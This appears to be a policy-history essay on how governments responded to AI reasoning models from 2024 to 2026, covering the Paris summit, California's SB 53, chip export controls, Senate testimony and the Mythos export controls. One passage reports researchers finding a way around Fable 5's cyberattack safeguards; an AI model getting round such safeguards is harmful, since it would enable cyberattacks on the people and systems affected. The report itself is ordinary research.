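These cases suggest that free access was not enough, even for a Chinese reasoning model. They cannot show whether the app's sudden popularity or the fall in share prices made the difference, because both peaked on about the same day. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) mentioned the falling shares in explaining his bill. The market crash also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event far better than test scores do.

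The reaction to R1 therefore supports only part of the visibility explanation. Officials responded to what they could see, which was a Chinese app at the top of the charts and a very large stock market loss. There is little sign that they learned what reasoning models could do by using R1, as senators had learned about chatbots from ChatGPT. No comparable case shows how they would have responded if an American model had caused the same crash.

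### The International AI Safety Report and o3

Governments received an explicit warning about o3 in the same fortnight, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared on 29 January. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Its 96 expert contributors included advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

The experts had stopped writing on 5 December, the day OpenAI released the full o1, so the main text could not cover o3. Bengio added a note of about a page near the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He thought the results suggested that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up, and that they could have "profound implications" for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. R1 showed that developers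 were already reducing the high cost of test-time compute.

Bengio acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would perform on open-ended work, and that he had no information that could confirm or rule out serious new dangers. He thought policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new models before much scientific evidence existed.

The ministers responsible for AI in France and Britain, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, signed a foreword two pages before the note. They promised to continue international work on AI safety and wrote that AI would not be adopted without it. They said that AI had grown more capable since the previous May but did not mention o3. The ministers may not have read the note, but a clear account of o3, by one of the world's best-known AI researchers, was in a document that governments had commissioned and that their ministers were about to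 discuss in Paris. Lack of information therefore cannot be the whole reason governments did so little about o3.

The same group of experts later found more evidence for Bengio's concern. In a foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that October, Bengio wrote that training models to reason step by step had created new challenges in biological risk, cyber security and human oversight of AI.

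### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. It was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, but its title no longer included the word "safety", as Vice President Vance pointed out on the second day. According to CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025), he told the audience "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" and said he had come to talk about opportunity.

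Vance said the United States aimed to stay ahead in AI, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and make sure it helped workers. He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", a line quoted in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. He spoke about AI in general and Europe's rules for it, and did not cite any particular model as a reason for the change.

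About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain did not. Britain's reason was quite different from Vance's. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough. At Bletchley in November 2023, the United States and Britain had joined China in recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris declaration contained much less about such risks, so even the countries that signed it were not repeating that warning.

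The summit's most concrete results were investments totalling well over $100 billion. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, wrote that long-term fears about AI had given way to short-term hopes of economic gain.

### The case for the turn to opportunity

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought governments had made a mistake in 2023 by panicking about machine learning, a technology that had existed for years, and trying to build a global system to control it. Like other supporters of the change, it did not think governments were ignoring a known danger. By February 2025, congressional staff at a Washington technology conference had seen that AI could do interesting things without posing an immediate threat of extinction, and many of them were charmed by DeepSeek.

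The group applied the same standard to the measures against China. It complained that officials called Chinese technology a threat without explaining what weakness an attacker would exploit, how widely, or with what effect. It also criticised Hawley's bill as another form of overregulation. Its position was therefore more consistent than that of politicians who opposed rules for American developers while demanding bans on Chinese ones.

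It is reasonable to ask for a specific account of the danger, and many warnings in 2023 had been vague. But OpenAI's safety report on o1 had since given part of one by describing how a model could help an expert reproduce a biological threat. Bengio's note had also pointed out that evidence of danger often lags behind new abilities.

Other supporters made an economic argument. Amit Elazari, who runs a policy intelligence company and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that lighter rules would help American companies compete with cheaper Chinese models. She still expected the administration to support security measures that served this aim, such as protecting AI companies from theft. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, replied that safeguards were normal in other industries and need not stop American companies from competing.

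Some safety advocates adapted to the new priorities. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, now promoted chip export controls and domestic chip production as ways to make AI safer. The AI Policy Institute spoke of keeping a strategic advantage over China while preventing catastrophes. They evidently thought policymakers in Washington would listen more readily to an argument about China than to one about what o3 could do.

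### Why other governments moved too

Trump's election can explain Vance's speech, but not the whole summit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France began planning the summit well before the election. France had also opposed strict EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, only 18 months after proposing to extend the AI Act to them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros to build such models. A former French minister who co-founded Mistral warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

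Britain and the EU changed their AI policies around the time of the summit. Days after it ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on more severe dangers. The European Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said she wanted to cut red tape and was not giving in to Vance.

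These changes count against the simplest form of the coalition explanation, which predicts that countries without a change of government would keep proposing restraints. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office, Britain's Labour government published a plan to use AI for economic growth. It still had not produced the AI bill it had promised in July 2024.

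## Later reactions to reasoning models, March to December 2025

ChatGPT took most of a year to have its full effect on policy, so a search for reactions to o1 and o3 has to continue well into 2025. Governments took many actions on AI that year, some of which clearly drew on reasoning models while others had no visible connection to them.

### California's expert report

The clearest connection is in California. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on how to oversee the most capable models. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

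*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) attributed the rapid improvement in models since the veto largely to chain-of-thought reasoning and greater use of test-time compute. It gave the test results of o1, o3 and R1 as examples, and noted that o3 had reached gold-medal level at the 2024 programming olympiad without any strategy that people had designed for the contest.

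The experts thought the evidence of danger had grown too. In one study, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI warned in its safety report on o3 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Seven months earlier, the company had said that o1-preview could help only experts.

Both findings came out after the March draft because OpenAI did not release o3 until April. Policymakers had largely ignored o3 when only its test scores were public, but two months after its release, official advice to a governor cited it as evidence. This fits the visibility explanation, though the people who noticed were specialists rather than politicians who had tried the model themselves.

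Bommasani and colleagues also advised against relying on training compute alone to decide which models a law should cover, partly because developers were shifting compute from training to test time. They suggested using training compute at most as a simple first filter. Test results or numbers of users could then identify the models that needed closer attention, although these were harder to measure. They did not endorse any particular bill.

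### From the report to SB 53

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, 18 days after OpenAI announced o3. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that he amended it in July to include the experts' findings. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which contains legislative staff's advice on the bill, lists the reasoning models o3 and R1 among the leading models and notes that o3 had beaten human experts on some tests. Legislators then wrote into the act that the experts' report and testimony at hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

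These documents connect o3 to a binding law, but they do not show that o3 caused it. Newsom had asked for expert advice before OpenAI announced o3, and Wiener would probably have tried again without it. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) does not mention any reasoning model and justifies the law partly by the federal government's failure to pass one. Reasoning models seem to have strengthened the case for a bill that already had a sponsor, on a subject Newsom had promised to revisit.

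SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their tests when they release a model. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees responsible for safety if they report certain dangers.

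To win over opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Committee staff called the result "very light-touch", while Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) called it one of the strongest sets of AI rules in the nation. Both descriptions were reasonable because no other state had a law on the safety of the most capable models.

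The law's definition of training compute includes reinforcement learning, which turns a standard model into a reasoning model. That wording is weak evidence of o1's influence, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train ordinary chatbots. The definition leaves out test-time compute, and it would not have covered R1. A common approximation for the computation needed to train the underlying model, V3, is:

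training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The further training for R1 used about a twentieth as much computation. Committee staff had named R1 as a leading model, yet its training used about a thirtieth of the computation at which the law would cover it. Legislators required a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, beginning by January 2027.

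### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. The AI Act had required the code by 2 May, and independent experts had begun drafting it in autumn 2024, so its publication date is not evidence of a reaction to o3.

Its contents are better evidence. The drafters told developers of the riskiest models to adjust test-time compute, among other things, so that their tests would not underestimate what a model could do. The drafters probably would not have mentioned test-time compute without models like o1, but they would still have written a chapter on testing.

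OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, and Meta refused. Developers that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The EU can also deal more easily than California with a model like R1. Bommasani and colleagues noted that EU regulators can consider test results and numbers of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the training threshold.

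### Nvidia's H20 chip

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need official approval to export its H20 chip to China. *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek* (Kang, 2025) reported that the restriction would remain indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules, which mainly limited how fast a chip could calculate, so the H20 was slow at training models but good at running them.

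A chip has to read a model's weights from memory each time the model generates a token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can generate text. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, a more powerful chip that the government had already banned from sale to China. If each token requires reading 40 gigabytes, a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about 100 seconds on the H20 and 119 on the H100. The real comparison is more complicated because companies serve many users at once.

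*The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, used this advantage to argue for a ban. It pointed out that o1 and R1 could improve their answers by using large amounts of test-time compute, and that developers also needed chips like the H20 for reinforcement learning. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* made a similar case.

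The analyst Anton Leicht disagreed in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, arguing that the H20 could not produce a leading model by itself and was mainly useful for running and improving already trained models. He thought an export ban would depart from the existing aim of limiting China's most advanced AI development. But he accepted that reasoning models had blurred the distinction between training a model and using it.

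Nobody has shown that test-time compute was the government's reason for restricting H20 exports. According to an IFP editor's note, officials told Nvidia that the exports violated restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia told investors that the new requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections with other chips. Memory speed makes the H20 good at running reasoning models, so the technical argument may have influenced officials. But fast memory and fast connections are also useful in supercomputers.

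R1 is a more plausible political influence than o1. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that some observers saw R1 as a reason to extend chip controls to the H20. The US government had reportedly shelved that restriction after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*.

In July the government told Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments. Becher calls this a quiet reversal in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The chairman of the House committee on China objected that the H20 had helped companies such as DeepSeek rise, Saleem reported on the technology site Wccftech. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Test-time compute was no less important than in April, so it can hardly have been the deciding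 factor. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's interests probably mattered more.

### Altman's second Senate testimony

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released o3. In 2023 he had asked for an agency that would license the most powerful models and require safety tests before release. This time the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be if the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

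Altman now asked for faster construction of data centres, more electricity and chip production, visas for skilled researchers, and legal clarity, according to the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether a federal agency should set AI standards, Altman said it was not necessary but could help. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft and two companies that supply computing power, said yes.

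Altman told Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, that self-regulation was not enough. But he also said he had become more worried about rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works".

Altman's views on the technology make this change harder to explain. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written statement for the new hearing, he said OpenAI was confident it would reach artificial general intelligence while Trump was in office. He had meant his 2023 licensing proposal for systems close to that level, which by his account were now less than four years away.

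He also told the senators in writing that OpenAI had found a way to make models more capable with test-time compute, and that scientists at US national laboratories were using its reasoning models. He presented this as progress that called for more investment. Neither he nor the committee's two leaders mentioned o1 or o3 in their opening remarks.

Senators were more relaxed than they had been in 2023. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better knowing these executives were in charge, and asked them to say in five words or less what they needed from the government. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the audience as largely friendly and deferential.

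The change extended to Democrats. Schatz said he did not think anyone on the committee, including the Democrats, was proposing European-style approval in advance. But this was a different committee from the one in 2023, with a different chair and purpose. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Cruz framed the hearing from the start as a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing and still supported licensing, were not members of this committee.

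One senator, Amy Klobuchar, asked about a weakness of reasoning models, though she did not use that term. She mentioned a *New York Times* report from that week that AI systems were making up more false information. The report focused on reasoning models. In an OpenAI test with questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, about twice as often as o1. Altman answered that on the whole the problem was getting much better, and Klobuchar moved on to fake sexual images of young people.

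### Comparing equal periods

The table gives the number of days from OpenAI's two announcements to the main events of 2025. It includes Trump's July AI Action Plan, which called for faster data-centre construction, more exports of American AI, and some testing for security risks.

| Event in 2025 | Date | Days after o1-preview | Days after o3 | Evidence of a link to reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
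| H20 restriction | 9 April | 209 | 110 | Outside experts made the argument, but officials gave another reason |
| Altman's second testimony | 8 May | 238 | 139 | A few lines in his written statement |
| California expert report | 17 June | 278 | 179 | Names o1, o3 and R1 |
| EU code of practice | 10 July | 301 | 202 | Advice on test-time compute, but a timetable set earlier |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | 314 | 215 | Date only; Trump ordered it in January |
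| SB 53 signed | 29 September | 382 | 283 | Draws on the expert report |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | 11 December | 455 | 356 | Date only |

Measured in days, governments reacted to o3 at least as quickly as they had to ChatGPT. Altman testified 167 days after ChatGPT's launch and again 139 days after o3's announcement. Biden signed his executive order 334 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Newsom signed SB 53 into law 283 days after o3's announcement. But counting from o1-preview, the first model of its kind, both the second testimony and SB 53 took longer than their 2023 counterparts.

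The count measures only elapsed time, not what led to each hearing. Senators held the 2023 hearing because of ChatGPT and the 2025 hearing because of competition with China. Each period also includes another major release. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by 104 days, and DeepSeek's R1 followed the announcement of o3 by 31 days.

Governments therefore did respond to reasoning models, but the US federal government does not appear to have responded with new duties for American developers. In the first 334 days after o3, it produced nothing like the company commitments and reporting rule that had followed ChatGPT in the same time.

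A state law is not a direct substitute for a federal order. California cannot use classified intelligence to test a model, negotiate with other governments or tell federal agencies what to do. Congress could also override SB 53. But a new governor cannot cancel the law just by signing an order, the way Trump cancelled Biden's. It also reaches most of the industry's leaders, since 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's office.

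The two measures also have different disclosure requirements. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs and test results to the federal government, while SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The public learns more under California's approach, but the government may learn less before a model is released.

### GPT-5 and the visibility explanation

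On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 to everyone, including free users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a system that automatically switched between quick answers and longer reasoning. Users no longer had to know what a reasoning model was or choose one from a menu.

Very few people had been choosing one. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's figures from three days after the launch:

| Type of user | Used a reasoning model on a given day, before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
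|---|---|---|
| Free | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus, $20 a month | 7% | 24% |

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) gave the earlier figure for free users as 1%. Both figures suggest that almost no free users used a reasoning model on a given day, though the proportion who had ever tried one was probably higher.

The figures support the visibility explanation in one respect. Free users had been able to try o3-mini since January, and Plus subscribers had access to stronger models, but only 7% of those subscribers used one on an average day. Most people who could have seen the advance for themselves had not done so, and the same may have been true of legislators.

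The response to GPT-5 suggests that limited public access was not the only reason earlier reasoning models drew little reaction. GPT-5 scored about 22 points higher on Epoch AI's common scale than GPT-4o, the standard ChatGPT model it replaced, roughly three times the estimated rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet Fast Company found the response on social media muted, with confusion and anger over the removal of older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which many users preferred, and raised subscribers' limits on reasoning after what TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* called widespread backlash.

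Officials seem to have paid little attention to GPT-5 itself. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model's reasoning version as high risk in biology, one level above the "medium" it had given o1-preview, but this did not lead to anything like the hearings and proposals of 2023.

Chatbots remained a political issue that autumn because of harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI. The same month, a Senate subcommittee heard from parents whose children had come to harm after long conversations with chatbots. One couple's 16-year-old son had used GPT-4o before his suicide. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed barring children from using them. The politicians were reacting to a danger any parent could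 understand, in products that had been available for some time.

The release of GPT-5 is evidence against the simple version of the visibility explanation, in which giving people a capable model is enough to prompt a policy reaction. It is weaker evidence against the version in which people have to see a change in something they do themselves. Even after the release, 93% of free users did not use reasoning on a given day, and someone asking for a recipe or a polite email might not have noticed an improvement. GPT-5 did familiar things better, whereas ChatGPT in 2022 did something most people had never seen a computer do. GPT-5 also came after months of promotion that had raised expectations. Both differences also fit the habituation explanation.

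### The federal push against state laws

In May 2025, while California was writing SB 53, the House passed a Republican budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted that the expert group published its advice while Congress was considering the ban.

Cruz promoted a version in the Senate that would have used federal broadband money to pressure states. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with him, then withdrew her support because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Republican governors and state officials also objected to losing their powers. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Reasoning models had little part in the argument, but without that vote Newsom might have had no enforceable law to sign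 in September. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement emphasised the lack of a comprehensive federal framework.

In the autumn, supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again, but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify burdensome state laws, withhold some broadband money from states that kept them, and propose a national law that would override many state rules but not those on child safety. Trump argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

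An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 would stay in force unless a court or Congress overturned it. Later in December, New York's governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. States whose governments had not changed kept restraining developers while the new federal government promoted them, which fits the coalition explanation. The Senate vote fits it less well, because almost every Republican senator had voted to let states keep regulating AI.

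## Claude Mythos in 2026, a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. That day, the US Treasury Secretary called in the heads of the country's largest banks to discuss the risks. The Secretary did so even though ordinary users could not try the model, midterm elections were seven months away, and the White House had restated its opposition to AI regulation less than three weeks earlier. This suggests that conditions like these do not explain why officials were quiet about o3.

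### The announcement and the bank meeting

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. An attacker can use such flaws to crash a machine, steal data or take control of a system. In a few weeks, the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

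Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before other developers built similar models. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank CEOs at the Treasury on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they had summoned the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, among others. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* dates the meeting to 10 April, which is apparently the date of the press reports. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting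 with Canadian banks on 10 April.

The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so public alarm can't have prompted it. Senior officials in 2026 acted on what a company and the banks had told them, before most people had heard of the model, whereas members of Congress in 2023 had tried ChatGPT at the same time as their voters.

### White House opposition to wider access

Some federal agencies soon wanted to use Mythos, even though the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February. The department had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting at the White House, which called it "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos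 Access* (2026).

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 29 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use the model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says the plan would have increased the number of companies with access from about 50 to 120. The White House had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the companies and the government. Anthropic denied that computing power was a problem. Meanwhile, other officials were drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use the model.

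In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025, would do the testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models as the government approves new medicines, which was close to what Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for in 2023.

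### The delayed executive order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken since the previous evening with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March.

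Trump's supporters disagreed among themselves. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted the order signed and had privately complained that the White House's cyber director was moving too slowly. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory tests of advanced models. The investors and technology executives who had joined Trump in 2024 could still delay a policy, but they no longer represented the whole coalition.

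On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it directs agencies to strengthen the government's defences and to help operators of services such as hospitals, banks and utilities. It puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was to develop secret tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

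The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had asked for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under a separate clause, nothing in the scheme authorised compulsory licensing.

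The order's criteria were based on what models can do, so it avoided the problem that reasoning models had exposed in training-compute thresholds, but it did not mention reasoning models or test-time compute.

### How much the order changed

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, thought the order changed little. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* pointed out that model sharing was voluntary and that most leading developers had already agreed to tests by the Commerce Department. The order mainly extended existing practice to more agencies. CSIS also thought that concern about Mythos had hardly altered the administration's general approach, and that technology executives still had great influence over it.

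In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) had made a similar point about the May draft. They called it about as mild as a serious response to such models could be, and noted that the president had still refused to sign it. They warned that without a settled procedure, the government would overreach in a crisis.

However, Breaking Defense (2026) correctly reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's role in setting the tests. The order still gave the agency no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found more continuity than change, and said that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's revoked order. Biden's reporting rule, though, had been compulsory.

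CSIS was right about the text of the order, but ten days later the same administration used a different legal power to take much more drastic action.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company warned the government.

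Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, at Trump's direction. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws. It said that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and open procedure. Outside security experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top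 AI models were revived*. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers had judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. These dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown one day late, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April, though it had announced only the Preview then. The controls lasted 18 days, and Axios' figure of 20 days seems to count both 12 June and 1 July.

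| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Official response | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank heads | None |
| 29 April | 22 | Press reports White House opposition to wider access | Pressure on Anthropic |
| 5 May | 28 | Testing agreements with three more companies | Voluntary tests |
| 21 May | 44 | Trump postpones the executive order | None |
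| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs the executive order | Voluntary early access |
| 12 June | 66 | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Compulsory limits on Anthropic |
| 30 June | 84 | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Conditions for Anthropic |

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the power to bring them back. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Altman had called advance approval "disastrous" a year earlier, but now said only that this was not quite the best process.

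Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* said the export controls amounted to licensing. The controls were certainly hard to reconcile with an order that had just ruled licensing out. The Commerce Department could move quickly because it already had the legal power, as Italy's data protection authority did when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023. Neither Anthropic nor any company planning the next release had an agreed procedure to follow.

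### Mythos and o3 compared

| | o3, December 2024 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | None for almost four months | None, but Fable 5 followed after two months |
| US election | Six weeks after the presidential vote | Seven months before the midterms |
| Time since ChatGPT | Just over two years | More than three years |
| US administration | Biden leaving, Trump promising fewer rules | Trump in office, opposed to new rules |
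| Main evidence | Scores on mathematics, programming and puzzles | Flaws in widely used software |
| First response from senior US officials | None known in the first month | Meeting on the same day |

Mythos is a clear counterexample to the visibility explanation, at least for officials, who held an emergency meeting and began planning tests while ordinary users had no access to the model. Public access did matter later, since the export controls came three days after Fable 5's release, but it mattered because more people might misuse the model. There is no sign that Bessent or Lutnick became worried by trying it.

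The election did not prevent a response either, and may have encouraged one, because voters were growing more hostile to data centres and more afraid for their jobs. Most of the early action came from the executive branch, which had more freedom than Congress during the campaign. In Congress, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan produced a draft bill on 4 June, but it would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

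Simple habituation doesn't explain the reaction to Mythos any better. By April 2026, officials had been hearing about new models for well over three years, yet they responded to this one faster than to ChatGPT. Mythos could still fit the theory if it counts as an unfamiliar kind of event, because no leading company had recently kept a finished model from the public over its hacking abilities. But the theory would then depend on what counts as unfamiliar, which is easy to decide after the fact.

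The coalition explanation fits best of the four. The vice president had dismissed safety worries in Paris in 2025, but the administration responded once a model threatened banks and national security, though Trump still disliked regulation in May 2026. The coalition had also changed since January 2025. The Week's *AI* repeats an argument from The Verge that technology companies lost an advocate inside the White House when Sacks left in March. His departure could have made a strong response easier, regardless of Mythos's capabilities.

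### Banks, payments and a model held back

The harm from Mythos was much easier to describe than the harm from o3. A minister could easily see the danger of a model that could break into every major operating system, but would have to work out why solving a quarter of a set of advanced mathematics problems might be dangerous. The biological risk that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview involved laboratory work and an attack that might never come, whereas criminals and foreign governments were already exploiting software flaws.

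The likely victims also had direct access to the people in charge. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that banks had warned the Treasury about the systems they use to send each other money. One of these, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers in the first three months of 2026, worth over $283 trillion, or more than $5 million each on average. Private alternatives lacked the capacity to replace it if it failed.

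Bessent and Powell therefore had a reason to act, because protecting the financial system was already their job, and the Federal Reserve had examiners who knew how banks worked. They could call a meeting without a new law or a theory of artificial general intelligence. No official had a comparable duty to respond to o3's high score on an abstract reasoning test.

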